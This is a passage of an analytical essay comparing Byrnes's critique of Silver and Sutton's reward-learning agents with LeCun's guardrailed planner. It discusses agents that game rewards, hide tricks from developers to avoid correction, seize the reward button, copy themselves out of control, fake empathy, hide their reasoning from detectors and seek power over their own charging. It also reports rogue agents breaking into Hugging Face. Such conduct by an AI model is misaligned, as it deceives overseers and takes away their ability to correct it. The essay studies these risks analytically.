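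The solution is to give the formula another input, such as a record of what the assistant has bought, which Silver and Sutton's proposal allows. A reward network that registered the order for sedatives could subtract a large penalty. So the inequality proves Byrnes's point for a formula with three weights, but not for every reward that a neural network could compute. Byrnes has no general proof. Instead, he challenges others to write down the reward function and offers to explain how an agent could game it. He says that putting a second learning algorithm inside the reward function would change how the agent games it, but wouldn't stop the gaming.

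Byrnes thinks that a safe reward probably exists, and the challenge doesn't rule one out. But it does show that the difficulty has moved to the feedback. However flexible the network is, the outer loop adjusts it to get better feedback, so the scheme can't be more trustworthy than that feedback. How much harm a bad reward does also depends on what the agent can do. The three-weight formula would do little harm in an app that can only send reminders, because the app couldn't carry out the plans that exploit the formula. Byrnes's case requires agents that have outgrown such limits, and his most important argument is about whether user feedback can still correct the reward once they have.

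### When an agent can foresee the fix

Developers already work with rewards that have loopholes. They train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". With the CoastRunners boat, for example, they could add waypoints along the course or delete the targets it kept hitting. Byrnes expects the method to work for a good while. When commenters raised the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, he called it a minor problem that the big companies would soon correct without any new ideas.

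He expects the loop to fail once an agent is good enough at planning in the real world. A person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed tomorrow packs a lunch. An agent that predicts its programmers will edit it can likewise choose a plan that works despite the edit. It might hide what it is doing, gather resources, and copy itself to computers the programmers don't control.

The fitness assistant example shows why this depends on how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose the two tricks earn a reward of 0.80 a day, and the assistant predicts that the developer will notice and block them after ten days. It would then have only the honest plan, which earns 0.7325 a day. Suppose also that it could hide the tricks permanently, which would reduce its reward by 0.01 a day.

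Over the next ten days, using the tricks openly earns 8.0 and hiding them earns 7.9, so the assistant has no reason to hide them. Over a hundred days, open use earns about 73.9 and hiding earns 79. The plan that the developer can't correct therefore earns more over the longer period, even though nobody gave the assistant a wish to deceive. This calculation assumes that the assistant knows about the developer and can keep the secret. Byrnes agrees that rewarding only short-term results could weaken the motive, as in MONA, a method that some of Silver's DeepMind colleagues have studied. But doing so would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

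Byrnes bases this step on reasoning about planners, not on an experiment. If he is right, the early record of these agents will be misleading, because their demonstrations and profits will keep improving until they threaten human survival. He compares this to slavery, which could be profitable for owners until a revolt. There might be warnings, such as an agent caught trying to conceal something, but he expects developers to train away the visible symptom, consider the problem solved and carry on.

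Defenders of Silver's position can reply that the order of events matters. One commenter, describing the view sympathetically, said that alignment is a real problem but people will be able to iterate on it before AI systems can do anything catastrophic. Another thought the outcome depends on when patching stops working. If it stops before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to find something better. If it lasts well beyond that point, AI systems may have solved the problem by then. The dangerous case is if patching stops working in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet be relied on for alignment research. This seems a fairer picture than a single point of sudden failure, though nobody in the discussion could say which case is likely.

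Some commenters preferred to assume that agents will have bad motives and to stop the agents from acting on them. A developer can restrict what an AI can do and reset its memory so that it has no chance to learn how the defences work. Byrnes thinks it is a bad plan to start a contest with ever more competent and hostile agents. Memory resets would also suit an experience-driven agent less well than a chatbot, because such an agent's memories are what make it valuable. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed argues for removing people from another correction loop, in which engineers find and fix errors in a simulator. He wants the agent to fix its own model of the world. He is talking about knowledge, not goals, but engineers would have fewer chances to notice that an agent's goals had gone wrong if it improved without them.

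### Whether commercial pressure would solve it

The longest exchange under Byrnes's essay was about whether companies will have to solve specification gaming just to make capable products. A commenter argued that AlphaZero largely avoided the problem because it is hard to cheat at Go, while science and programming offer many opportunities to cheat. If a company set a million AI researchers to work on improving AI, and they produced papers that only looked good and code that only passed its tests, progress would, in the commenter's view, stop until someone found a fundamental fix. The same fix might help with safety.

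Byrnes replied that a company could rely on a button that delivers the reward. The owner would tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, wait a year after the money arrived, check for law-breaking and other misconduct, and only then press the button. The agent would get no reward for faking success, and nobody would have to define success in code. Byrnes likens this to giving someone a few hits of an addictive drug and then controlling the supply. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but he expects any agent powerful enough to worry about to be able to do this. The arrangement would make money until the agent became able to seize the button.

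The commenter objected that automation loses most of its value if a person has to check the work, and that an agent graded by people can't get far beyond what experts can judge. Byrnes thinks people can judge results without expertise. For example, someone who knows nothing about making umbrellas can still tell whether one keeps them dry.

He seems right about products whose faults show up in use. Commercial pressure will probably remove the kinds of gaming that customers notice, but it gives companies much less reason to remove the kinds that nobody notices or that do their damage after the sale. Byrnes himself says that the button would not work for alignment research, because an agent would learn to write whatever convinces people, and experts in that field have been convinced by wrong arguments before. The commenter was more hopeful because checking a solution is usually much easier than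 finding one. Both agreed that it would be real cause for optimism if an agent clearly could take the button and left it alone.

### Learning about people without learning to care

None of this seems to describe today's chatbots, which are mostly pleasant to deal with. Byrnes attributes this to the unusual way language models acquire their behaviour. When the next letter in the pretraining text is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in the same place, so a record of what people do turns directly into a tendency to do it. Human brains work differently. Predicting what a friend will say means predicting sounds, while speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

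People do imitate each other, but Byrnes argues that they do it because they want to. Seeing someone they admire on a skateboard may make them want to take it up, and seeing someone they despise on one may put them off. An agent without human social drives would have neither reaction. If it saw a man queueing for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but not that queueing is the decent thing to do. It might come to understand the man's thoughts and feelings very well, as a hunter understands an animal, without caring what happened to him.

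Sutton describes language models in almost the same terms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he said that they learn from a situation and what a person did in it, with the implication that they should do the same, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Sutton sees this as a reason to move on to agents that learn from consequences, while Byrnes sees it as the main reason that current models are fairly safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he allows that the apparent niceness of Anthropic's model Claude is some evidence for optimism about current language models, but he expects future AI to be too different for that evidence to apply.

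Their agreement strengthens the argument, but the argument applies to some systems much more than to others. Byrnes is describing agents that learn all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement. Silver's superlearner, as its investors describe it, would be one. An agent that began as a language model and kept learning would start with human habits, and might keep them for some time. A reward network trained on human writing would also add some human standards, but the agent would still have an incentive to find behaviour that the network failed to penalise.

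The argument also applies to Silver and Sutton's comparison with how people set goals for one another. Most people who do so want to be liked and to follow the rules, at least to some extent. Byrnes warns against assuming that rewarding an agent for good behaviour will give it the same attitude. If cooperating benefits the agent in 95% of situations, it can learn to cooperate in those and do something else in the other 5%. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths empathy and taught them to fake it better. An office bonus scheme can still work with a few employees like that because colleagues and courts can restrain them. It is much less clear what would restrain an agent more capable than everyone around it.

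### Sutton on who should set the goals

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X a day after the critique appeared, and Byrnes answered with a thread of his own. In his talks and interviews, Sutton raises the different question of whether anyone should have central control over what AI systems want. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, he writes that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek "decentralized cooperation". He sees AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and thinks people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

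Sutton made the point repeatedly in 2025. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* covers a talk in which he put calls to align or pause AI in the same category. In June, he said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In September, he told a conference in Shanghai that people fear AI more than they should and that the fear is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

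Sutton held this view before he wrote the essay with Silver. At a 2023 discussion recorded in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he compared AI systems to free individuals. People find common ground despite having different goals, and he thought AI agents might too. He called for reconsidering the widespread belief that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic.

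A reward that each user can adjust fits this outlook quite well, since it spreads control among millions of people, but it is harder to reconcile with agents that set their own goals. The goal in the joint essay is an AI that users can reliably steer towards any behaviour they want, and a free individual cannot be steered that way. The essay may be a compromise between its two authors. Silver says alignment needs a lot of research, and he has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

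Byrnes objects most strongly to a talk in which Sutton asked whether AIs are threatening us and said, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes points out that the joint essay is entirely about AIs that don't exist yet, and reasons confidently about how they will learn. He also notes that Europeans who came to the Americas could have gained by trading peacefully with the people who lived there, but gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Cooperation between groups with different goals is most stable when fighting would do serious harm to both sides. A commenter added that this condition would fail if AI systems could win a conflict with few losses and didn't need human labour.

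Byrnes doesn't accuse Sutton of wanting people to die out, and notes that Sutton denies it. He suspects Sutton thinks we must either build superintelligence as fast as possible or prevent it forever with a worldwide dictatorship. Byrnes proposes a third option, which is to build superintelligence that cares about people. He compares it to working adults who could take everything their retired parents own, but who like having their parents around. Sutton is probably right that a central authority with the power to set every AI's goals would itself be dangerous. That is a good reason to be careful about who controls AI, but whether a user who wants a considerate agent can get one is a separate, technical question.

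### The 2026 restatement and its critics

In February 2026 Byrnes made the case more generally in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Random actions would almost never found successful companies and run them for years, so an AI that does this must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks that in practice it must either copy what skilled people do or have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism.

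In his account, the search makes an agent ruthless because it looks for any means that works. Even an objective as harmless as "it's good if the human is happy" leads the agent to maximise the probability of happiness, perhaps with drugs. Similarly, the agent ends up treating "it's bad to lie" as "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and he expects this to limit how far they can go beyond human knowledge. If so, someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can go further. If language models can go that far, he thinks they will have to become consequentialists to do it. Discoveries by language models therefore don't refute the argument, although they weaken his forecast that a different kind of AI will be needed.

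To explain why he thinks AI can't keep advancing by imitation alone, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans had the same brains in 30,000 BC as they do now, and they invented writing, science and industry without anyone supplying training data. To do the same, the models would need a filter for choosing which new ideas to keep. He argues that this filter would have to select ideas by their results, or errors would accumulate. Over the centuries, the models would then be shaped less by what they had learned from people and more by what the filter rewarded.

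One commenter replied that developers could keep training an agent's character for as long as it keeps learning. If that training always makes up a fixed share of the total, its influence need not fade to nothing, which answers Byrnes's point about dilution. Like the KL penalty in chatbot training, it would be a part of the objective that keeps pulling the agent back towards human-like behaviour. The commenter thought this would more likely than not produce AI systems that stay nice, but was less sure about superintelligence. Byrnes asked where the endless new training data would come from, and what would keep it tied to the truth. Someone or something would also have to judge the agent's character, and a capable agent would have a reason to game the judge.

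Another critic argued that someone who only pretends to care about their friends, and exploits them when it seems safe, soon loses most of them, because people are good at reading one another. The critic thought overseers could put much more pressure on an AI, since they could watch everything it does, rerun situations with small changes, and look inside the network. Byrnes replied that a superintelligent agent could work out what the overseers hoped to see and do it whenever they might be looking. He added that if they looked inside and found scheming, retraining from scratch would produce it again, and training the agent not to trigger the detector would teach it to hide its thoughts. He may well be right about that, though a developer with a reliable detector would at least know not to release the agent.

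Critics also questioned whether there are only two routes to superintelligence. Byrnes answered that if there were a plausible third, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a weak argument because the field changes so quickly. But a third route would help only if it avoided searching for whatever gets results. The two main proposals put to him were building more elaborate software around language models and training the models on their own best reasoning. He thought both would fail before reaching superintelligence.

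Human beings are the hardest case for Byrnes to explain. They plan, pursue distant goals and have built a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), he concedes that pessimists must explain this. His own explanation is that the human brain has an unusual built-in reward connected with other people's approval. If so, planning for results does not have to make an agent ruthless, and the right reward function could prevent it. Byrnes accepts this, which is why he thinks a solution probably exists.

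### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree that useful agents will pursue goals. Gillen explains in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that a superhuman AI would have to, because it can deal with new obstacles only if it chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to. Silver and Sutton want agents to have that ability. They disagree with Byrnes about whether people will still be able to change an agent's goals once it is capable enough to stop them. Silver's paperclip example assumes that they will, since the reward changes in response to people's distress. Byrnes assumes that a capable agent will have predicted the change and prepared for it. Which assumption fits the fitness assistant depends on whether it can hide the shaking machine.

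Byrnes has described two results that would make him doubt his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining on human data, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model kept a decent character after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. If Ineffable Intelligence builds what its investors describe, it would be running something close to the first experiment.

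## Fixed drives and guardrail costs in LeCun's planner

Silver and Byrnes disagree about whether people can correct an agent's goal in time. Yann LeCun's design relies much less on correction. It keeps the most important part of the goal in a module that can't learn, and the agent checks its plans against that module before it acts. LeCun described the design in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He had not built such an agent. He aimed to combine existing ideas, and said that other researchers had already put forward almost all of them.

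### The parts of the agent

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife from a drawer to a chopping board. In LeCun's design, its *perception* module uses camera images and other sensor readings to estimate the current state, including where the knife and board are and who is in the room. The *actor* proposes a series of movements, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. A *short-term memory* records real and predicted states and the cost assigned to each. The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task, for instance by setting perception to look for drawer handles and ignore light switches.

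The *cost module* gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". The module has two parts, the critic and the hard-wired *intrinsic cost*, which scores how bad a state is right now, much as pain and hunger do in an animal.

To train the critic, the agent looks up a past state in its memory and the intrinsic cost it recorded later. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction.

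Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Here s is a state, each IC_i is one hard-wired drive, such as avoiding extreme heat, and each TC_j is one learned prediction (TC stands for trainable cost). The weights u and v determine how much each term counts.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable. Neither learning nor anyone outside the agent may change it, because otherwise the agent might drift towards bad behaviour. But only the terms of the cost are fixed. The configurator sets their weights so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect.

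LeCun warns in the 2022 paper that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including the terms that act as safety guardrails. He suggests that simple reweighting may be appropriate for the intrinsic cost, and that the critic can be adjusted more flexibly. But reweighting alone could still weaken a guardrail. A developer could set a minimum for the guardrail weights or prevent the configurator from changing them, but LeCun proposes neither. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

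### One planning cycle

LeCun calls planning Mode-2, by analogy with "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thinking. For the robot with the knife, one cycle would go like this:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0]. The knife is in the gripper, the board is three metres away, and a person is standing in between.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions. Its first proposal might be to roll straight ahead.
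3. The world model predicts the results one step at a time. It predicts s[1] from s[0] and the first action, then s[2] from s[1] and the second action, and so on.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total. The agent repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a plan with a low cost.
6. The robot carries out the first action of that plan, or the first few.
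7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which the agent can use later to train the critic. The robot then looks around again and makes a new plan.

The total in the fourth step is

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

or the cost of each predicted state, added up over the T steps of the plan. This is model predictive control, and control engineers have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost. Replanning after every step or two also limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the person moves, the next cycle starts from their new position.

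In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. LeCun's agent contains its own cost function, so it can calculate how a small change in each movement would change the total cost, which speeds up the search for a better plan. A robot with a guardrail against cutting people could also reject a dangerous plan without having cut anyone. This advantage over trial-and-error learning comes from planning, not from keeping the cost fixed. Silver and Sutton's agents could do the same if they applied their reward network to predicted states.

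The sum covers only T steps. If the robot plans five seconds ahead and the danger is ten seconds away, the intrinsic cost never scores the dangerous state, and only the critic can penalize the plan for it. So the agent's caution about anything beyond its planning horizon depends on the critic's learned prediction, even though the guardrail itself is fixed.

The cost module also scores the agent's description of the world, which may leave things out. Many world models try to predict every pixel of the next video frame, but LeCun prefers the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts a simplified description and drops details that are too hard to predict, such as leaves moving in the wind. This makes prediction much more practical, but the model could also drop a detail as small as a child's fingertips at the edge of the chopping board, and a guardrail can't penalise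 something that is missing from the description. The 2022 paper suggests training the model to predict certain chosen quantities as well, so that they stay in the description. LeCun's aim is to make the description more useful for particular tasks, but a developer could also use this training to preserve the distance between the blade and the nearest hand.

### Acting without planning

Planning takes a lot of computation, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. For routine actions, LeCun proposes a fast mode, Mode-1, in which a policy chooses an action directly from the current state. To train the policy, the agent first solves a task by planning, then adjusts the policy until its output is close to the actions the planner chose, so that it can later do the task without planning.

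The guardrails do not apply directly in this mode. LeCun writes that the fast process uses neither the world model nor the cost. The cost module still scores the current state and stores the result, but the score is not used to choose the action. The guardrails affect the policy only through the plans it learned from. If the planner always kept the knife a metre away from people, the policy will probably do so too in similar kitchens. But if those plans involved only standing adults, the policy might not react to a toddler sitting on the floor. The planner would have calculated a guardrail cost for the toddler if perception had detected the child.

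A policy can also outlast the settings that produced it. Suppose the configurator turned a guardrail down for one task, and the agent trained a policy on the resulting plans. Turning the guardrail back up would change the planner's choices immediately, but the policy would keep making the old choices until the agent retrained it.

The agent can run several of these policies at once, so planning may cover only a small part of what it is doing. The robot might plan its route across the kitchen but let these policies control its grip and the swing of its arm. LeCun describes a safer arrangement, in which the policy only suggests a plan and the planner then improves it. The guardrails would then apply again, but this would take more computation than using the policy alone. He presents this arrangement as a way to speed up planning, though, and does not require it when people are nearby.

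### Guardrails at every step and every level

The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only briefly, but they are much more prominent in LeCun's later talks on what he calls objective-driven AI. In his March lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the agent's objective into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent looks for actions that minimise both kinds of objective together.

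In his diagrams the task cost applies to the final state, while the guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted path. With a weight λ (lambda) on the guardrails, like the weights in the 2022 paper, this comes to

$$F = C_{\text{task}}(s[T]) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s[t])$$

where G is the guardrail cost of a state. Scoring the whole path matters because a plan can end well after going badly. The knife might arrive on the board with nobody hurt, although the robot swung it past someone's face on the way.

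LeCun also puts guardrails at every level of a plan. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level plans large steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a plane. Each step becomes a goal for the level below, which works out how to go down to the street and find a taxi. Still lower levels plan the movements themselves. Each level can detect different dangers. A kitchen robot's top level might detect that a route goes through a room full of children, but only the lowest level controls the angle of the blade, and it has no information about where the route leads.

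The levels can also conflict. The top level might send the robot through a narrow doorway where somebody is standing. The lower level then can't both reach its goal and keep its distance from the person. If the agent just adds up the costs, the lower level may squeeze past. It would be better for the top level to choose another route, which is more likely if the agent plans all the levels together. LeCun recommended planning the levels together in 2022, though to find better plans in general and not specifically for safety.

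LeCun describes these systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the further training that developers use to make a language model polite and cautious. It changes how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, but nothing checks the answer against a rule before the model produces it. In LeCun's planner, every plan has to pass through the cost module. A prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its fine-tuning would not work on the planner unless it also changed the costs, their weights or the predictions.

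LeCun's other argument against language models is weaker. If each word (strictly, each token, a word or part of one) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a 1% chance of error per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that language models could not be made factual or controllable without a major redesign. This calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk and that a model can never recover from a mistake. If so, long, correct answers should be extremely rare. By October 2026, LeCun himself was telling an audience in Seoul that AI could prove mathematical theorems, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

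The case for checking plans doesn't depend on the formula. But the design guarantees only that the check takes place. The check prevents harm only if someone has written a good guardrail and the world model predicts the harm. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, including how to prevent bad plans when the model is uncertain.

He also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted. If the robot expected the knife to stay on the board and it slid off, the agent would correct its model of how knives slide. This process does not adjust the guardrails, so no amount of success at a task could train them away. It can adjust the critic, however, whose predictions are added to the same total as the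 guardrail costs.

An objective-driven agent can also learn from human behaviour. One method in the 2022 paper is to watch an expert, infer the objective the expert seems to be pursuing, and build it into the critic. Another is to train the fast policy to reproduce the expert's actions. The agent could therefore have some prior towards imitating humans, but LeCun doesn't rely on one to keep it safe.

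### Penalties and limits

How well a guardrail protects depends on what the agent does when safety and the task conflict. Suppose the robot can carry the knife close past the person, with a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5. It can also take a slower route that keeps well away from them, with a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0.

| Rule | Close pass | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
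| Add the guardrail cost, with weight 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | Detour |
| Add the guardrail cost, with weight 0.3 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 4 | Close pass |
| Reject any plan with a guardrail cost above 1 | Not allowed | 4 | Detour |

The first two rules are *soft penalties*, so the robot accepts danger whenever the benefit to the task outweighs the penalty. Here it switches to the close pass when the weight drops below 0.4. The last rule is a *hard limit* that excludes the close pass at any weight.

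Under a soft penalty, the robot's choice can change even if the weight stays the same. If a delivery blocks part of the detour and raises the detour's task cost to 8, the robot picks the close pass at weight 1, because its total cost is 7. Under the hard limit, the robot would still take the detour. If there were no detour, the hard limit would rule out every plan, so the robot would need a safe fallback, such as stopping and putting the knife down.

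LeCun describes guardrails as soft penalties. In the 2022 paper he adds up weighted costs, and in the Harvard slides the agent minimises the objectives. But some of his wording suggests a hard limit. He says in the slides that guardrails can make systems "safe by construction", and in the paper he treats satisfying constraints and minimising energy as much the same thing. They are the same only if the penalty for breaking a constraint outweighs the gain from any possible task. A developer could add such a penalty, but one that jumps from zero to an enormous number makes planning harder, because the agent's fastest search methods rely on costs that change smoothly.

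Adding up costs over time can favor plans in which the robot rushes past the person. Suppose the guardrail cost of 5 consists of 1 for each of five steps that the robot spends near the person. If it rushed past in two steps, the guardrail cost would fall to 2. Arriving sooner might also cut the task cost to 1. The total would then be 3, which beats the detour, although rushing past someone while holding a knife is more dangerous than moving slowly. The limit of 1 on the total guardrail cost would still rule this out. With a soft penalty, the developer would have to think of adding a separate cost for moving fast near people.

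Even with a hard limit, an agent's behaviour depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody is about to step out from behind the fridge. The close pass then has a guardrail cost of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the average is 0.5. That is below the limit of 1, and the average total of 2.5 is lower than the detour's 4, so a robot that plans for the average case would go close under either rule. A robot that plans for the worst case would use the full 5 and take the detour. LeCun says that agents could plan in either way, and in 2022 he suggested a compromise that penalises the variance of the cost as well as its average. The variance here is 2.25, so adding it with a weight of 1 would raise the close pass to 4.75, and the robot would take the detour.

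### The guardrails LeCun has named

Many of the drives in LeCun's 2022 paper would protect the robot itself. They would raise its cost for excessive force on its body, dangerous electrical, chemical and thermal environments, heavy power use and low energy reserves. Other drives concern people. LeCun suggests that a robot could seek human company, enjoy praise, find people's pain unpleasant and feel good when people nearby are happy. The cost would also rise when the robot was "wielding dangerous tools".

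That drive makes sense only as a soft penalty. A hard limit on holding dangerous tools would stop the kitchen robot from ever picking up a knife. With a penalty, the robot would pick one up only when there was something worth cutting, and put it down soon afterwards. So a practical robot would probably need both hard limits and soft penalties, and somebody would have to decide which dangers it may accept for a task.

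In August 2025, LeCun named "submission to humans" and empathy as guardrails. He had already said in the Harvard slides that objective-driven systems "will be made subservient to humans". Submission and empathy are much harder to turn into a cost than extreme heat, which the robot can measure with a thermometer. A submission cost would need a way to decide whose instructions count, what they mean, and what to do when two people disagree. Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write such a cost.

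LeCun compares designing guardrails to making laws, which he describes as designing objectives for human and superhuman entities. The comparison is helpful, but it fits badly with immutable guardrails, because legislatures amend laws when people find loopholes. In the same slides, he proposes to solve the alignment problem by trial and error, testing systems in sandboxes, which are closed environments where they can't affect anything outside. Immutable guardrails are compatible with trial and error if "immutable" means that a running agent can't change its guardrails, while its developers can write better ones for the next version. In that case, LeCun's approach also depends on people noticing mistakes in time, although they would have to notice them in tests, before release.

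LeCun wants the main AI systems to be open source, with shared guardrails, so that different groups can adapt them to their own languages and cultures. But anyone who can modify an open system can also remove its guardrails. If powerful AI is misused, he says, the "Good Guys' AI police" will defeat it. He may be right, but that protection would come from the balance of power between AI systems, not from their design.

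### LeCun and AMI Labs in 2026

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that LeCun had left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. He is its chairman. The company is based in Paris and is developing the models for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026).

LeCun is much less worried about AI than many of the people who build it. In an interview published in Fortune on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had no concerns about a recent series of incidents involving rogue agents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.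 He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

If so, the incidents support his case for guardrails, since an agent that does exactly what it is asked will also do harmful things that nobody thought to forbid. They are less encouraging for his plan to find good guardrails by testing agents in sandboxes, because a leading AI company's sandboxes had just failed to contain its agents. An agent with a badly written guardrail would presumably be tested in something similar. Better engineering could fix the sandboxes, as LeCun says, but his approach needs secure sandboxes before it can produce reliable guardrails.

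At a discussion of industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that any system that acts has to be able to predict the results of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He asked how anyone could otherwise make sure that it would behave safely. 金融界 reported his view that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain language models, and that objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before they act. He admitted that this would not be simple, but thought engineers could solve it.

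At the same event he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI improves gradually in many areas, so a system able to dominate humanity could not suddenly appear. According to 박, he also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is compatible with his other remarks if fine-tuning makes such answers rarer without ruling them out. The comparison with jets depends on the standards. Aircraft engineers know how strong a wing has to be and can test one until it breaks, but nobody has yet shown how to test whether a guardrail covers enough of what matters.

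Two days later, also in Seoul, the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido talked about making world models useful to robots. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, described an earlier study in which a robot arm had to pick up and move an object. The robot never succeeded when it planned the whole task at once, but it succeeded 70% of the time when one world model set intermediate goals, such as reaching the object and lifting it, and another worked out the movements. This is some evidence for LeCun's idea of planning at several levels, though the result concerns task completion, not safety.

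Garrido also proposed combining a world model with a vision-language-action model, a fast system that chooses movements from camera images and written instructions. The fast model would suggest several actions, and the world model would predict their results and help select one. This would close much of the gap in LeCun's fast mode, because the agent would predict the results of every action before taking it. It would also bring back some imitation, since developers usually build vision-language-action models from pretrained language models and train them on recordings of people controlling robots.

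A prediction helps with safety only if the agent scores the predicted state for danger. 김 notes that a robot's mistakes can cause collisions and injuries, but does not mention guardrail costs in Garrido's proposal. None of these October reports describes which guardrails AMI's systems would have or how heavily the systems would weight them. Longer tasks would make any guardrail less reliable, because errors build up as the world model predicts further ahead. To address the computing demands of long tasks, Garrido suggested planning in stages and running calculations in parallel.

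## Whether fixed costs can stand for human welfare

LeCun's agents would need a cost for making people unhappy, because he wants them to enjoy human company and find people's pain unpleasant. Such a cost is much harder to write than the fairly simple one for bringing a knife too close to a hand. Byrnes examined this problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023). He thinks the architecture might lead to AI that is kind and controllable, but only if somebody first works out what the intrinsic cost should contain. If developers just followed the hints in LeCun's paper, Byrnes would expect an agent that doesn't care about human welfare and tries to escape human control.

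LeCun seems to find designing an objective less daunting than Byrnes does. In the 2022 paper, LeCun prefers to give an agent an objective rather than program its behaviour directly, partly because this "merely requires to design an objective". Byrnes considers designing that objective an unsolved research problem and has spent years on it.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's examples of hard-wired drives include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that all three would give a capable agent reasons to seek power over its own situation. Suppose the kitchen robot's cost rises as its battery runs down, and the robot predicts that its owners may not recharge it. It could lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them into recharging it, or better still by arranging to charge itself without anyone's permission. Pain would give it a similar reason to act if people might damage it or refuse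 to repair it, and so would curiosity if its owners might run out of new things for it to do.

This is instrumental convergence again, but these drives make it more persistent, because a battery keeps running down after a task such as carrying a knife to a board has ended. LeCun wants the agent to minimise its intrinsic cost over the long run, and the critic brings later costs into the plan. The agent could therefore have a reason to secure next month's electricity, unlike a robot that planned only five seconds ahead.

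Developers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes argues that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that goals developers do want, such as designing a better solar cell, cause the same problem. He is probably right about curiosity, but hunger looks easier to remove than he suggests. A developer could program the robot to return to its charger at 20% battery and shut down at 5%, without giving it a cost for hunger. That would remove one reason for it to resist its owners, but not any reason that came from its task.

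Treating the agent well might also make it cooperate, since people who feel hunger and pain often make excellent colleagues. Byrnes replies that people also have other drives, including kindness and a wish to follow norms. An agent with only the selfish drives might cooperate only as long as cooperation kept it charged. Whether good treatment would be enough therefore depends largely on whether anyone can write the social drives.

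### A score for other people's happiness

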